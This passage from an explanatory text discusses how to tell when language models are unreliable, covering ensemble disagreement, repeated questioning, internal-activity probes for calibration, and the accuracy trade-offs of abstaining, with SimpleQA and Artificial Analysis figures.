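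Another method, the idea behind the ten averaged networks, is to look for disagreement among several models. It works only to the extent that the models make different mistakes. Suppose five models are each wrong in 20% of cases. If their errors are independent, all five will be wrong together in about one case in 3,000, so agreement is very reassuring. If they all learned the same errors from the same faulty records, they will be wrong together in 20% of cases, and their agreement adds nothing to a single model's answer. Models trained on the same data usually fall somewhere in between, but they can make nearly the same errors when the data has a gap, as with the five cyclone networks that all forecast a weak Hurricane Lee without any warning. Models from different companies may share errors too, because their training text overlaps.

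Asking a model the same question several times can expose some guesses. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times and got three different wrong dates. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that hasn't learned someone's birthday has no basis for giving the same date each time. But language models also reproduce errors from their training data, and their answers are more likely to agree when that data repeats a popular misconception. Claude Opus 5.5 also repeated most of its mistakes on the satellite questions in *EarthRecord* on all three attempts.

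A third, promising method reads signals from the network's internal activity. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) reports a direction in that activity that gave well-calibrated information about whether an answer was right. The model's stated confidence depended on a different, almost unrelated direction. When Miao and Ungar used the accuracy signal to adjust the stated confidence, the calibration error fell substantially. The models therefore contained information about their own reliability that their stated confidence left out. Researchers can thus use internal signals to assess a network's reliability, whereas Kahneman and Klein thought experts could not assess their own well.

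But the detector needs training on questions with known answers, and it may not work on other kinds of question. Kadavath and colleagues trained an extra output on trivia that also read internal activity, and its AUC fell from 0.86 on trivia to 0.61 on the last words of passages. A detector also can't separate a falsehood from a fact if the network's internal activity is the same for both, which may happen when the training data consistently repeated the falsehood.

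### What abstaining buys

A model that knows when it is unreliable can leave those cases to a person or to a slower method. The benefit is higher accuracy on the cases it does answer, and the cost is that it answers fewer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a web page about the research by Kalai and colleagues, compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last row follows from the others:

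| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer | 52% | 1% |
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Right, as a share of questions answered | 46% | 24% |

gpt-5-thinking-mini gave almost as many right answers as the other model and about a third as many wrong ones. The two models may differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of abstaining. Even though gpt-5-thinking-mini declined half the questions, it was wrong more often than right on the ones it answered.

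Models have since improved on a similar test by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. Its scores run from −100 to 100. Zero means as many wrong answers as right ones, and declining to answer doesn't lower the score. At the test's launch, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that even the best models scored only slightly above zero. In its more recent results, Gemini 4 Carbon is first with 54 and Claude Fable 5.1 is third with 46. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, so Gemini 4 Carbon ranked above it by giving fewer wrong answers. If the score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, Fable 5.1 answered about 22% of the questions wrong and declined 10%, while Gemini 4 Carbon answered at most 14% wrong.

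The effect of reasoning on abstention is less clear. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* reports that the o1 models declined to answer more often than GPT-4o models, perhaps because they could use reasoning to recognise what they didn't know. But ffrench-Constant and colleagues cite AbstentionBench, a benchmark of unanswerable questions, on which reasoning training could make models worse at declining. Training on problems that all have an answer may teach a model to always give one.

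Abstaining is least dependable on unfamiliar cases, where users need it most. Suppose a hospital accepts only the answers that the model in the worked example gives with 90% confidence. This raises accuracy from 74.5% to 88% on familiar cases, but only from 52.5% to 60% on unfamiliar ones. The model abstains on half the cases in both groups, so the hospital couldn't detect the drop in accuracy by tracking how often the model abstains. It would have to check whether the accepted answers were right.
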